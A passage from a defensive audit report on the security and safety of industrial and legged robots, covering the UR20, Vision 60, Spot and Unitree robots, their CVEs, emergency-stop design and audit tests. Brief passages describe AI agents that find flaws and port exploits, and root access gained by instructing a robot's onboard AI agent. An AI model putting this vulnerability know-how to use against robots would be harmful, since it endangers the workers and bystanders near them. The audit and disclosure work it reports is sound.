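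Owners also had little warning of how important the update was. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) dates version 5.25.1 to 19 March, seven weeks before the flaw became public, and mentions only "Security fixes". Withholding details gives owners time to update before attackers learn where to look. But an owner who has already validated a robot cell may not want to change its software when the release note gives so little reason to.

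For owners who can't update at once, Universal Robots recommends isolating the arm behind a firewall, limiting access to trusted machines and disabling the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it. Disabling the server may not be reliable, because some services in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 kept running while the screen showed them as disabled, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026). The notice does not specify whether the Dashboard Server was one of them. The arm's firewall worked correctly, so using it to close the port was safer. An auditor should test from another device whether the port is closed.

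According to the same notice, some services continued to accept remote commands while a person was controlling the arm with the teach pendant. This breaks OSHA's rule of a single point of control. Universal Robots found the fault in its own tests and had no reports of it from customers. The company considered an accident unlikely but warned that one could be fatal.

A security update can also disturb a safety function. Version 5.25.0 inverted the signals that the arm sends over PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety signals across a factory network. An owner who updates from 5.24 to 5.25.1 gets this change along with the security fix. A safety PLC (a programmable controller certified for safety functions) would then misread the arm's signals until someone reprogrammed it. The auditor should ask for proof that the update was installed and a record of stop tests done afterwards.

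### What an intruder could do within the safety limits

Mens describes the UR20's task computer as a general-purpose Linux machine. The safety functions run separately. In *Cobots vs. Hackers*, Dodds (2026) interviewed Martin Olesen, head of software product management at Universal Robots. Olesen said the arm's protective stops and its speed and force limits should hold "even if the main application controller is compromised". He concluded that fears of hackers ordering arms to strike workers aren't warranted today.

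Separation is a strong protection, but Olesen concludes more than his argument supports. If the limits hold, an intruder cannot make the arm move faster or press harder than they allow, and the scanner can still stop it. But even within the speed and force limits, the intruder might start the arm when a worker expects it to stay still, or open the gripper while it holds a heavy part above someone's hand. Mens says that full control of a single arm may endanger people, and Universal Robots acknowledges elsewhere that attacks on factory systems can sometimes raise safety concerns.

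The harm an intruder could do depends partly on how loosely the integrator set the safety limits. Suppose the normal program moves the gripper at 0.5 m/s and the safety limit is 1.5 m/s. An intruder could triple the speed before the safety controller intervened, and the gripper would then carry nine times as much kinetic energy. An auditor who measured collisions only while the normal program was running would miss this. Setting the limits close to what the task needs reduces the harm an intruder could do. Collision and stopping tests should cover the highest speed the limits allow.

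An intruder could also change which side of a part touches the worker. The force limit at the bench might be acceptable only because the normal program always presents a flat pad, and a different program could turn a sharp corner outwards. Rounding the corner or enclosing the gripper would protect the worker whichever program runs.

### How the arm protects its safety settings

Separation also protects people only if the intruder cannot change the limits. Universal Robots' *Software Handbook* (2025) describes how someone is supposed to change them in PolyScope 5:

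1. The person unlocks the settings with a safety password, which the owner must have set beforehand.
2. The arm stays powered off while the person edits the settings.
3. The person applies the changes and restarts the system. A window then displays the new settings.
4. The person inspects the settings and confirms them, and the software saves them in the installation, the file that describes how this arm is set up.

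The touchscreen shows the safety checksum in its top right corner. According to the handbook, integrators should tell operators to look at it before working near the arm. The Dashboard Server also will not load an installation whose safety settings still need confirmation.

These steps should catch most mistakes, but it is less clear how well they resist an intruder on the task computer. The operator types the password, confirms the settings and reads the checksum on a screen that the task software controls. Universal Robots' public manuals don't explain whether the safety controller independently verifies that a person confirmed the change, or whether a compromised task computer could keep displaying the old checksum. The company may have good answers in its design files, which an auditor should ask to see.

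The handbook gives the checksum's length as four or eight digits. If the digits are decimal, a four-digit checksum has only 10,000 possible values. That is enough to reveal most accidental changes, but a matching checksum is weak evidence that nobody changed the settings deliberately. Comparing the live settings with the record gives stronger evidence, as long as the owner stores the record away from the robot.

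*Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang, 2022) describes four weaknesses in the update process of the UR3, an older Universal Robots arm, running version 3 of its software. The weaknesses could lead to total compromise of the robot. Someone who gained control of the operating system could remove the password protection and then change any safety setting. An auditor therefore shouldn't count the password as a barrier against an intruder who already controls the computer that checks it. The paper doesn't report whether the checksum would have revealed the change, and its results don't show that the same attack is possible on a UR20.

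Owners can also undermine the password by leaving it at the default. PolyScope X, Universal Robots' newer software, comes with a default safety password, and *Safety Configuration*, the company's public instructions, includes it. The auditor should check that the owner has changed the password and find out who knows the new one.

### From the demonstrations of 2017 to the 2026 patch

In 2017, the security company IOActive showed that a remote attacker could change the safety settings of a collaborative arm. SecurityWeek reported that IOActive's researchers had examined robots from six makers, including Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. According to RTInsights' *Industrial Cobots Are a Different Kind IoT Security Threat*, Rethink Robotics quickly patched its arms, while IOActive complained that Universal Robots had ignored the findings.

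In the same year, Davide Quarta and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano and Trend Micro examined a controller made by ABB, another maker of large industrial arms. They showed that an intruder on the network could take over the controller and alter the arm's movements. Chan and colleagues cite their work for the finding that attackers can learn a great deal about a robot without buying one, because makers publish manuals, simulators and parts of the robot's internal software online. So auditors shouldn't rely on a controller's obscurity to protect it.

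Quarta's team then reported flaws in Universal Robots' controllers to the US government, including one that IOActive had already disclosed. In the resulting 2018 CISA advisory, the maker advised users to restrict physical access, connect the arm to a network only if the application required it, and never connect it directly to the internet.

Universal Robots has since added more protections. Its *Secure setup of UR cobots* lists settings in PolyScope 5.10 and later that let owners restrict inbound connections and disable unused services. New arms now ship with their network ports closed. When Mens reported the flaw, the company fixed it before it became public and thanked her, a marked change from its reported response to IOActive.

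According to the handbook, some communication interfaces still cannot authenticate or encrypt a connection. IOActive's question about safety settings also still needs to be tested publicly on a current arm. The 2017 attack may no longer work, but the new menu of network settings doesn't prove that it would fail.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

Auditors can use the IEC 62443 standards to examine industrial networks. They divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and then list the conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. In this plant, the UR20, scanner and safety relay might form one zone, the other machines on the line another, and the office computers a third. The conduits might include the link from the line's main controller to the arm and a supplier's remote-support connection.

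A conduit may also carry safety signals. A safety PLC can stop the Universal Robots arm over the network through PROFIsafe. The protocol can detect lost or corrupted messages, but it was designed to handle faults rather than attacks. If a cell uses PROFIsafe, the auditor should check who else can send messages on that network and whether the arm stops when the connection drops.

The handbook's network rules can conflict with the way owners use the arm. They allow no inbound connections from adjacent networks and require an encrypted tunnel for any connection that crosses a zone boundary. But owners enable the Dashboard Server so that another machine can send commands to the arm. That machine therefore belongs in the arm's zone, under equally strict protection, or the owner needs a documented exception. Olesen calls segmentation, or dividing the network into zones, "the single most effective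 control".

IEC 62443 also has four security levels (SLs), which describe the attacker that a zone or component should resist:

| Level | Attacker | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident | A technician connects to the wrong arm |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills | A former employee uses a published tool |
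| SL 3 | A sophisticated attacker who knows industrial systems | A skilled criminal group studies this controller |
| SL 4 | A sophisticated attacker with extensive resources and strong motivation | A state targets the factory |

The owner chooses a target security level (SL) for each zone, the maker states which level a component can support, and the auditor examines the level the finished installation achieves. The three levels can differ. For example, an arm that supports SL 2 achieves less if the owner leaves a shared password taped to the teach pendant. A security level is also separate from a performance level (PL), so a circuit rated PL d could still take its limits from a file that an intruder can edit.

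Part 4-2 of IEC 62443 contains the technical component requirements (CRs). CR 1.1 covers identifying and authenticating human users, CR 2.1 enforcing what each user may do, and CR 3.1 protecting messages against alteration. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops its products. Dodds reports that Teradyne Robotics, the parent company of Universal Robots, holds a certificate to part 4-1, and that Universal Robots is working towards SL 1 under part 4-2 for PolyScope X by 2027. The existing certificate is evidence of an orderly development process, but it does not show that a UR20 with PolyScope 5 meets the component requirements.

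### A seven-minute check by an AI agent

Alias Robotics' *IEC 62443 Compliance Assessment for the Universal Robots UR3e* describes how the firm used an AI agent to check a smaller arm against SL 1. The agent found the UR3e on the local network, connected to its services, tested whether they had the required controls and wrote a compliance report. This took seven minutes and cost about 0.5 euros. Alias Robotics reports that critical services accepted connections without authentication and that the arm failed CR 1.1, CR 2.1 and CR 3.1.

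Alias Robotics sells a robot security product and promotes the AI framework used in the test, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses and in showing that its agent finds them quickly. The main finding is still plausible, because Universal Robots acknowledges that some interfaces have no authentication. The agent probably confirmed a known design choice rather than discovering a hidden defect.

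A check this short leaves much of an audit undone. The published account doesn't give the arm's software version or explain how its owner had configured the firewall, and these details matter because new arms have closed ports. The account also mentions only a few of the standard's many component requirements. An agent that probes services from the network cannot observe how staff handle passwords or whether they can restore the arm from a backup, and this agent tested no safety functions. The Dashboard Server may be acceptable in a well-protected zone even though it fails a component requirement, because the owner can compensate with controls elsewhere in the system.

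Such checks are still useful for finding changes between full audits because they cost little. At the reported price, checking 200 arms weekly would cost about 5,200 euros a year. A check could find a port that somebody opened for a repair and forgot to close. A person would have to review the results, and the owner should try the agent on a spare arm first. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one factory controller to another, and that the experiment eventually left the device unusable.

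Intruders can use the same kind of help. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes a Claroty experiment in which an AI agent reproduced known flaws in refrigeration controllers. If an agent can get from a device's software to root access (full control of its operating system) in half an hour, owners probably have less time than before to install a fix after its release.

### Testing the settings and the stops together

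The security and safety auditors should now test the UR20 together, with the owner's written permission, on a spare arm or in a cell that nobody can enter. They should first find out whether anyone can change the safety settings from the network. The penetration tester records whether an ordinary machine on the line can reach the arm. The tester then uses authorised administrator access to the task computer to represent an intruder who has already broken in, and tries to make one harmless change to the safety settings, such as lowering a speed limit slightly. If the safety controller accepts the change without a person confirming it at the arm, the auditors have found a serious weakness, even if the network is well protected today.

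Next, to test whether anyone would notice an attack, the auditors have a supervisor make an authorised change to the same speed limit and watch whether the next operator spots the new checksum before starting work. If operators rely on the touchscreen alone, the auditors should ask the maker how the checksum gets from the safety controller to the screen. If detection depends on the compromised computer, it needs an independent check, such as measuring the arm's top speed with external equipment.

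The auditors also test whether the stops work without relying on the task computer. PolyScope normally slows or stops the arm before it breaks a limit, so an ordinary program that requests too much speed may test only PolyScope. The auditors therefore need a special test version of the software from the maker, or the maker's records of tests in which PolyScope did not enforce the limits. Without either, they can still freeze or overload the task computer while the arm moves, then trigger the scanner, the gate and the emergency stop in separate trials.

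The auditors should measure each stopping time with an instrument outside the robot, since an intruder could falsify the robot's own log. According to University of York guidance on collaborative arms, security measures should not compromise a system's speed, reliability or reaction times. The auditors should therefore repeat the measurements after the owner installs a new firewall or encrypts a connection, particularly where stop signals travel over the network. If the scanner stop then takes a tenth of a second longer, the scanner's field has to grow by 160 mm.

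## Who can command or stop a Vision 60 robot dog

The UR20 works behind a fence, and its scanner can stop it whatever program is running. A robot dog walks among people, and its operator may be elsewhere on the site with a tablet. If the move and stop commands share one radio link, an intruder who takes over that link can interfere with both.

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that the US company Ghost Robotics makes for difficult terrain and harsh conditions. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has published two advisories about it, both titled *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*. The first, dated 17 October 2025, describes three flaws, and the second, dated 27 July 2026, describes three more.

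### Six flaws and their effects

The most serious flaw, from 2025, scores 9.2 out of 10 under CVSS version 4.0. The robot and its tablet exchanged messages without encryption, and the robot did not check who sent them, so another computer could pose as the tablet and take full control. The robot can connect over a mobile network as well as Wi-Fi, which probably explains why INCIBE rates only this flaw as open to attack from a distant network.

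The 2026 advisory concerns the operator's app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control pages without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop. Someone with an altered copy of the app could also join while the operator was in control, see the video and partly control the robot without the operator noticing. An intruder on the local network could disconnect the operator, connect to the robot instead and keep the operator from regaining control.

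| Flaw | Affected version | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108 | 0.27.2 | A stranger poses as the tablet and takes full control | 9.2 |
| CVE-2025-41109 | 0.27.2 | A device plugged into the robot joins its network and can read its data | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-41110 | 0.27.2 | Login details stored in the app give full control | 7.0 |
| CVE-2026-12989 | App 5.5.0 | A stranger on the Wi-Fi can move or stop the robot without logging in | 8.7 |
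| CVE-2026-12990 | App 5.5.0 | A second session runs without the operator noticing | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | App 5.5.0 | An intruder cuts the operator off and keeps them out | 8.7 |

INCIBE appears to have swapped the scores of two of the 2025 flaws. It rates the open ports as exploitable from a nearby network, although an intruder has to touch them, and the login details as requiring physical access, although they work over Wi-Fi. *CVE-2025-41110* (2025), the security company Tenable's record of the login flaw, gives it a score of 8.8 on an older version of the scale and lists it as exploitable from a nearby network. An owner who fixed the flaws in the order of INCIBE's scores would deal with the ports before the login details, which are easier to exploit.

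As with the UR20's flaw, an auditor has to regrade these flaws for the site, because losing control of the robot on a staircase during a shift change is much more dangerous than losing control of it in an empty yard at night. None of the six ratings counts any effects beyond the robot, although according to the 2025 advisory an intruder could damage the robot's surroundings.

Both advisories state that nobody had reported a solution. Neither records any attacks that used the flaws or includes a reply from Ghost Robotics. NIST's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), the US database entry for the most serious flaw, links only to INCIBE's advisory. Ghost Robotics may still have sent fixes directly to its customers, so an owner should ask the company in writing which version fixes each flaw.

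The version numbers don't show whether the 2025 flaws have been fixed. The 2025 advisory uses 0.27.2 for both the robot and its app, while the 2026 advisory gives the app's version as 5.5.0, and neither explains how the two numbering schemes relate. The auditor should record the robot's version and the app's version separately. Until the maker confirms the fixes, the auditor also shouldn't count the Wi-Fi password as protection against the 2026 flaws, because the app may contain the login details and the robot's ports may accept any device.

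### How an unprotected emergency stop fails

A stranger can trigger an emergency stop if it uses a channel that doesn't check identity. This can be dangerous because a legged robot needs power to balance. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm® Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) describes what happens when a safety-related stop cuts power to Spot, a similar robot dog that weighs 40.5 kg with its arm. On flat ground, Spot sinks and its arm collapses, but on a slope or stairs the robot may tip over. The manual tells operators to assume that Spot may need 1.2 metres in front and behind, and 2 metres to either side, to come to rest. A stranger could therefore injure someone by triggering the stop while the robot is on the stairs above them.

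Repeated false stops may also tempt the owner to disable the stop, as nuisance trips do in a factory cell.

The operator may also be unable to stop the robot. For example, an intruder may have taken over the connection when the operator sees the robot walking towards a person and presses the stop button. This is usually the more dangerous failure because the robot keeps moving.

A common protection is a heartbeat, a regular message that the robot must receive to keep moving. This works against a dead battery or a jammed radio, but it may not work against the flaw that lets an intruder cut off the Vision 60's operator. If the intruder's device sends its own heartbeat, the robot still has a working link, so the missing-heartbeat check does not stop it. The operator's device therefore has to send the heartbeat with proof of its identity, and another device must not be able to replace it unnoticed.

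Even then, an intruder can jam the radio and make the robot stop, because encryption does not prevent jamming. In a good design, an outsider may be able to stop the robot, but nobody can keep it moving against the operator's wishes.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Anyone who sees a robot about to hurt somebody should be able to stop it without a password, but only an authorised person should be able to make it walk. Requiring a login for both functions would prevent a bystander without one from stopping the robot, while a stranger could drive it if neither function required a login.

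A physical button on the robot resolves much of this conflict. Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal (2024), in *Cableless control of machinery*, a guide for the Dutch technology association FME, quote the emergency stop standard, ISO 13850. If a machine has an emergency stop on a wireless control, the standard requires at least one other that is permanently available on the machine itself. An intruder on the network cannot press a physical button, or block one whose circuit cuts motor power directly. *E-Stop*, by the drone and robot software company DroneDeploy, describes such a button on the rear of Spot. However, someone has to approach a moving robot to press it, and a person in the robot's path is at the opposite end from a rear button.

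A separate radio stop can halt a robot from a distance. According to MyBotShop's *Robotic Manipulator Safety*, the Husky A300, a wheeled robot, can have a wireless emergency stop that engages automatically if it loses contact with its transmitter. Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* describes a hardwired circuit on Spot that runs through the ports for add-on equipment and cuts power to the motors when broken. An owner could connect a radio stop's receiver to this circuit so that the stop wouldn't depend on Spot's network software, but Spot would still fall if it were standing when the motors lost power.

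Permissions can also differ by function. Several people might carry devices that can stop the robot, while only one can steer it and only a trained person can reset it. Under ISO 13850, if the person at the wireless control can't see the whole area the stop covers, someone must also check why the machine stopped and then use a fixed reset on or near it. If a robot dog stops behind a building, for example, someone has to go and check it before it can be reset.

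An ordinary tablet is poorly suited to serve as an emergency stop. Bastiaans and colleagues would let one steer a machine and bring it to a controlled stop, but they require signal verification and added stop hardware before it can serve as an emergency stop. If the tablet loses its connection, the red stop button stays on the screen and can mislead people into thinking it still works. ISO 13850 requires a way to tell active stop devices from inactive ones, such as a light that goes out, a cover or a proper storage place.

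IEC 62745, the standard for wireless machine controls, is being revised. The draft from IEC (2025) has a section on cybersecurity and sets grades of protection against jamming and the recording and replay of signals. The draft may change, but an auditor can already ask a manufacturer about both kinds of protection.

### One commander at a time

Boston Dynamics, the US maker of Spot, publishes much of the robot's control design. Its *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) states that everyone who operates Spot needs an account that the owner controls, and that encryption protects the commands. A few services work without a login, such as the login page and a service that identifies the robot, but none of those the company lists commands the robot to move.

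An account establishes who may command Spot in general, but several people and programs may have one. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains how Spot decides which of them has control authority at a given moment:

1. A program asks for a lease, which represents ownership of the robot. Spot grants it if nobody else holds it.
2. The program keeps sending signals to show that it is still there.
3. Every movement command carries a version of the lease, and Spot rejects the command if that lease is out of date.
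4. The program returns the lease when it has finished. If its signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program can acquire it.

Spot's leases are numbered. If the operator's tablet holds lease 5 and a patrol program then takes control with lease 6, Spot rejects any tablet command that arrives afterward under lease 5, because 6 is higher. The patrol program can delegate control to a navigation service by adding a second number, which gives the service lease [6, 1]. This still outranks [5, 13] because Spot compares the first numbers first.

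Leases come close to OSHA's single point of control, but a program can take one by force. Boston Dynamics instructs programmers to reserve this for a person who knows what they are taking control from, but its description of leases mentions no check that a person approved the takeover. The "acquire" function in DroneDeploy's software takes the lease by force if another program holds it. Two such programs could repeatedly take control from each other, even though only one program would command Spot at a time. The owner therefore needs a rule for who may take over from whom, such as letting the operator's tablet displace the patrol program but not the reverse.

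Leases can also cover parts of the robot. One program may hold the lease for the legs while another holds the lease for the arm, although the arm's movements affect the robot's balance. An auditor who wants a single point of control when the robot is near people should check that one program holds the lease for the whole body.

A lease would not have been enough to protect the Vision 60, because a stranger who can connect to a robot can also request its lease. A lease like Spot's also would not have stopped the second session from watching the video, since reading Spot's camera images requires no lease. A robot needs authentication to keep outsiders out before a lease can determine which authorised user is in command.

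### What Boston Dynamics claims for Spot's stop

Spot's stop system is separate from the lease. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the owner can register one or more programs or devices as stop endpoints. The motors get power only while every endpoint checks in on time and permits motion. A tablet that has lost the lease but remains an endpoint can therefore still stop the robot, either by withdrawing permission or by failing to check in.

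Each time an endpoint checks in, the robot sends it a new number, and the endpoint must calculate the correct answer from that number to reset the timer. The calculation is simple and public, so a correct answer shows that a live program is responding, but not whose program it is. The account and the encrypted connection have to establish that.

Boston Dynamics (2023) claims in a data sheet for universities that Spot's "Emergency Stop meets ISO 13850". The 2025 manual for Spot with its arm says that its protective and emergency stops cut power immediately, with a maximum response time of 200 milliseconds. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes the network service more modestly, as a "software stop" and a secondary check that the operator is still connected.

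Neither description of the network service gives it a performance level or a PFH, so an auditor can't treat the software stop as equivalent to the UR20's PL d emergency stop. The maker should state which of Spot's stops the ISO 13850 claim covers and what performance level each one reaches.

The settings matter as much as the design. Since software version 3.3, Spot can operate without any stop endpoint. If the owner uses one, the timeout can be as long as 65,530 seconds (just over 18 hours), which would make the check-in useless for protecting a person nearby. Some owners add their own rules. UW Robot Learning (2023), a university laboratory, requires users to set up the tablet as a stop outdoors, even when another program is driving Spot. It also requires at least two people to be present and forbids anyone to stand downhill of the robot.

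Operators also need to know which stop they are using. On Spot's tablet, pressing STOP once makes the robot stand still under power, and pressing it twice quickly cuts power to the motors. On stairs, a frightened operator who presses twice could make the robot fall.

### Two metres before it begins to stop

When a robot loses its link to the operator, it keeps moving until the timeout expires:

distance before stopping begins = speed × timeout

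At 2 m/s with a 1-second timeout, the robot covers 2 metres before the timeout expires. If it then takes 0.2 seconds to respond and slows steadily at 2 m/s², it travels another 0.4 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, for a total of 3.4 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s shortens the gap by a further 1.6 metres during the timeout alone.

A half-second timeout would halve the first distance to 1 metre. Under EN 62745, the European version of the wireless standard, the timeout should come from a risk assessment but should not exceed 0.5 seconds. Bastiaans and colleagues treat this recommended maximum as a firm limit, but their guide excludes machines that operate autonomously, so it suits a robot dog under manual control better than one that patrols alone.

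Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example of optional settings for an autonomous robot that loses contact. Spot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts walking back along its route after 15, cuts power to its motors after 25 and switches off after 60. A robot that walked at 2 m/s for the first 15 seconds would cover 30 metres before it turned back. Spot might stop much sooner, because Boston Dynamics advises programmers to send short commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops if the program fails. The auditor has to find out how the robot behaves with the owner's programs.

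Automatic return can restore the link, but until it does, the robot is walking and no one can stop it by radio. This may be acceptable on an empty service road, but if people use the route, the robot needs onboard protection.

If the timeout is very short, a robot in a building with patchy Wi-Fi may stop every few minutes, and a stop that cuts power could make it fall. The owner may then lengthen the timeout until people no longer complain. Stopping in stages would be better. The robot could stop walking and stand still after half a second without a signal, sit down if the connection does not return, and cut power only once it is stable. IEC 60204-1, the standard on machines' electrical equipment, allows for this by noting that some machines need to reach a predetermined state before they stop.

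### Testing who is in command

With the owner's permission, the auditor can test these functions in an empty, level area, starting at low speed. A colleague should be ready to stop the robot using a method that doesn't depend on the link under test.

| Test | What the auditor does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | Drives the robot from one authorised tablet while a colleague tries to move it, and then stop it, from another | The robot rejects the colleague's movement commands but obeys the stop |
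| Handover | Transfers control while the robot is walking | The robot stands still until the new operator confirms, then rejects movement commands from the old tablet |
| Lost link | Switches off the tablet while the robot is walking | The robot stops within the documented distance and stays still when the link returns |
| Delayed link | Adds a growing delay to the connection | The operator gets a warning, and the robot slows or stops at a documented limit |
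| Stale command | Holds back a movement command on a test network and releases it after a stop or handover | The robot rejects the command |
| Restart | Triggers each stop and then resets it | The robot stays still until it receives a separate start command |
| Command record | Gives the log to someone who missed the tests | That person can tell who gave each command and whether the robot accepted it |

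The test with two controllers should include a device without an account. The robot should deny that device all access, including to the video. On a Vision 60, this would show whether the flaws described in the 2026 advisory remain. If they do, the owner should keep the robot away from people until the maker supplies a fix.

As with the UR20's stops, the auditor should repeat the lost-link test at full speed and load, and measure the stopping distances with an external camera. The joysticks on Spot's tablet go to sleep when the screen turns off through inactivity, so the auditor should test that as well as switching off the tablet. Another authorised device should stay connected during one of the runs, to check that its messages don't keep the robot walking after the operator's tablet stops sending them.

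Delayed messages can be harder for the robot to detect than missing ones. If every heartbeat arrives 600 milliseconds late, the gaps between them stay the same, and a timer that measures only the gaps won't expire. If the video is equally late, a robot moving at 2 m/s is 1.2 metres ahead of where the operator sees it, and it travels further before the operator's delayed stop command arrives. The robot therefore has to check how old the messages are as well as how regularly they arrive.

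The stale-command test needs to cover both commands that arrive after a handover and old commands from someone who still holds the lease. Spot's lease numbers should catch the first kind but may not catch the second. The test is particularly important for the Vision 60 because the 2025 advisory reported that an intruder could record and reuse the operator's messages.

Restarting also needs careful testing. MyBotShop warns that the Husky A300 may start moving as soon as someone presses its safety restart button. Someone who has just freed a trapped colleague might still be standing beside the robot. Restoring the link or the power should not clear an emergency stop.

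The record should show the time, account, device, command and robot's response. It should also include rejected commands, which may be the only sign that somebody tried to take control. Spot's leases list the programs that have held them, which helps to trace a handover but doesn't identify the person. If five guards share one account, the log cannot show which of them sent the robot down the stairs. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, owners can read Spot's performance metrics but not its encrypted service logs. An owner who may have to investigate an accident without the maker's help should therefore keep a separate command log.

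On a Vision 60 with the 2025 flaw, even a complete log could be wrong about who sent a command, since an intruder posing as the tablet might appear in it as the operator. The auditor should compare the log with a video of the tests and check that the clocks agree. If the tablet's clock is two seconds behind the robot's, a command the operator sent just after a stop could appear in the log as coming before it.

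## Outside security assessments of Unitree robots

INCIBE's advisories record no fix for the Vision 60, so they offer little evidence of how a maker repairs a robot after an assessment. Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company founded in 2016, has a longer public record. It makes robot dogs, including the Go2 and B2, and humanoids, including the G1 and H1. Outside researchers have published at least five rounds of findings on its robots since April 2025.

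Outsiders test Unitree's robots mainly because they are available and affordable, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The number of known flaws therefore partly reflects how many people have looked for them, and doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than robots that no outsider has bought and opened.

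The first round concerned a remote-access service on the Go1, an older robot dog, that owners had not been told about. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers who found the service, could not say whether Unitree intended it for surveillance or whether it was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management keys to another company's cloud service, that it had already discontinued the Go1, and that later models did not use the service. An auditor can rarely establish what a maker intended, but can still record that the service existed, who could use it and whether the owner knew.

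### How researchers examine a robot

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes an assessment of the G1. The assessors began by taking the robot apart in stages and identifying its computers, sensors and connectors. They found exposed debugging connectors, which would matter if an owner left the robot unattended in public.

The assessors then copied the robot's firmware, the software installed on its computers, and studied the programs without running them. This method can reveal a stored key or a missing check, but it can't show whether the robot ever uses a particular piece of code, so they also mapped the services that were running. On the G1, one program supervises 26 others, including those for walking, voice and updates. An auditor can use such a map to see which services a stranger can reach and which have full control of the computer.

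The assessors also observed the robot's network traffic. Encryption hides the content from outside the robot, so they recorded some of the data inside it, just before encryption. The results cover only the recording period and the robot's activity during that time.

Reviewing the phone app and the cloud service takes more care, because other customers also use the maker's servers. Researchers can take the app apart on their own computer to see what it requests from the cloud. To find out whether the cloud checks who owns a robot, they should use only their own accounts and robots, under rules the maker has agreed to.

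The G1 assessment did not take this last step. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes running an AI agent on the robot to look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The servers rejected the agent's anonymous logins. The team prepared logins that used the robot's own certificate but did not use them, for ethical reasons. That limit was proper, but it left much of the cloud untested, and later researchers found serious flaws there.

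### September 2025: one flaw in four models

Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw they called UniPwn on 20 September 2025. Owners connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted these messages, but every robot used the same key. The robots also passed the Wi-Fi details to the operating system without sanitizing them, so a stranger within Bluetooth range could gain root access.

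According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw affected the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 because their firmware comes from a common codebase. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also list the R1, a cheaper humanoid, as affected. An auditor of one model should therefore check findings about the maker's other models, even those that look nothing like it.

The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. GCVE (2025) reproduces an official triage that marks the flaw as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Neither the warning nor the triage measures how far an infection would spread.

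Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company stopped replying in July, and the researchers then decided to publish. Mayoral-Vilches said Unitree had also ignored other disclosures. On 29 September, the company said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. Owners could not tell from this statement which flaws remained. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

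Owners can also fail to respond to security warnings. Makris said he tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in the UK, which was testing a Go2, but received no answer. An organisation that uses a robot in public needs a monitored contact address for such warnings.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of the G1's telemetry, the data it automatically reports to its maker. The robot connected to two remote servers within five seconds of starting and sent a report every 300 seconds. Each report contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, every joint's torque and temperature, the computer's load, and which services were switched on. The researchers found no notice to the user or request for consent, which they argue breaches European data protection law.

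Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre saw microphone, camera and lidar data moving between programs inside the G1, along with software that could stream video to a cloud service. This is evidence of what the robot could send, but they did not show that it sends sound or video to Unitree. The abstract of Mayoral-Vilches' longer report includes audio and visual data among the information transmitted, but the three researchers' joint paper says their limited inspection could not confirm this.

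The published figures also leave a gap. Each recorded report was about 4.6 kilobytes, but the paper gives the data rate of the main connection as 1.03 megabits per second:

1.03 megabits per second × 300 seconds ÷ 8 = about 39 megabytes

That is more than 8,000 times the size of one report. The connection may have carried data that the recording missed, or the rate may describe a short burst. An auditor could settle this by measuring all the data that leaves the robot over several days, both while it is idle and while people talk near it.

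Unitree says its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it. According to Pandaily, the company says that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region, and that it does not collect private data without consent. "Health status" could reasonably cover battery and joint readings, but it less clearly covers a list of active voice and camera services. An auditor can easily test the offline claim by resetting a robot, authorising nothing and watching whether it tries to connect.

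The evidence that the G1 was vulnerable to local eavesdropping is stronger. The robot did not encrypt the messages between its own programs, so anyone on the same local network segment, possibly including a visitor on the office Wi-Fi, could have collected its audio, video and lidar data.

### The later rounds

In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented another assessment, *Skynet Starter Kit*, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany. They examined the robots' Bluetooth, long-range radio link, live video and control connection, and cloud service, and gained root access by giving instructions to the robot's AI agent. They reported that a flaw in the cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. An intruder could use this flaw from another country, without being near the robot as UniPwn required.

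Olivier Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, spent seven days working on a Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways they gained root access. The first used the robot's internal messaging. According to the US vulnerability database's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-27509* (NVD, 2026), any device on the network could join this messaging without a login and plant a program. The program ran when someone pressed a button on the handheld controller, and it remained after a restart.

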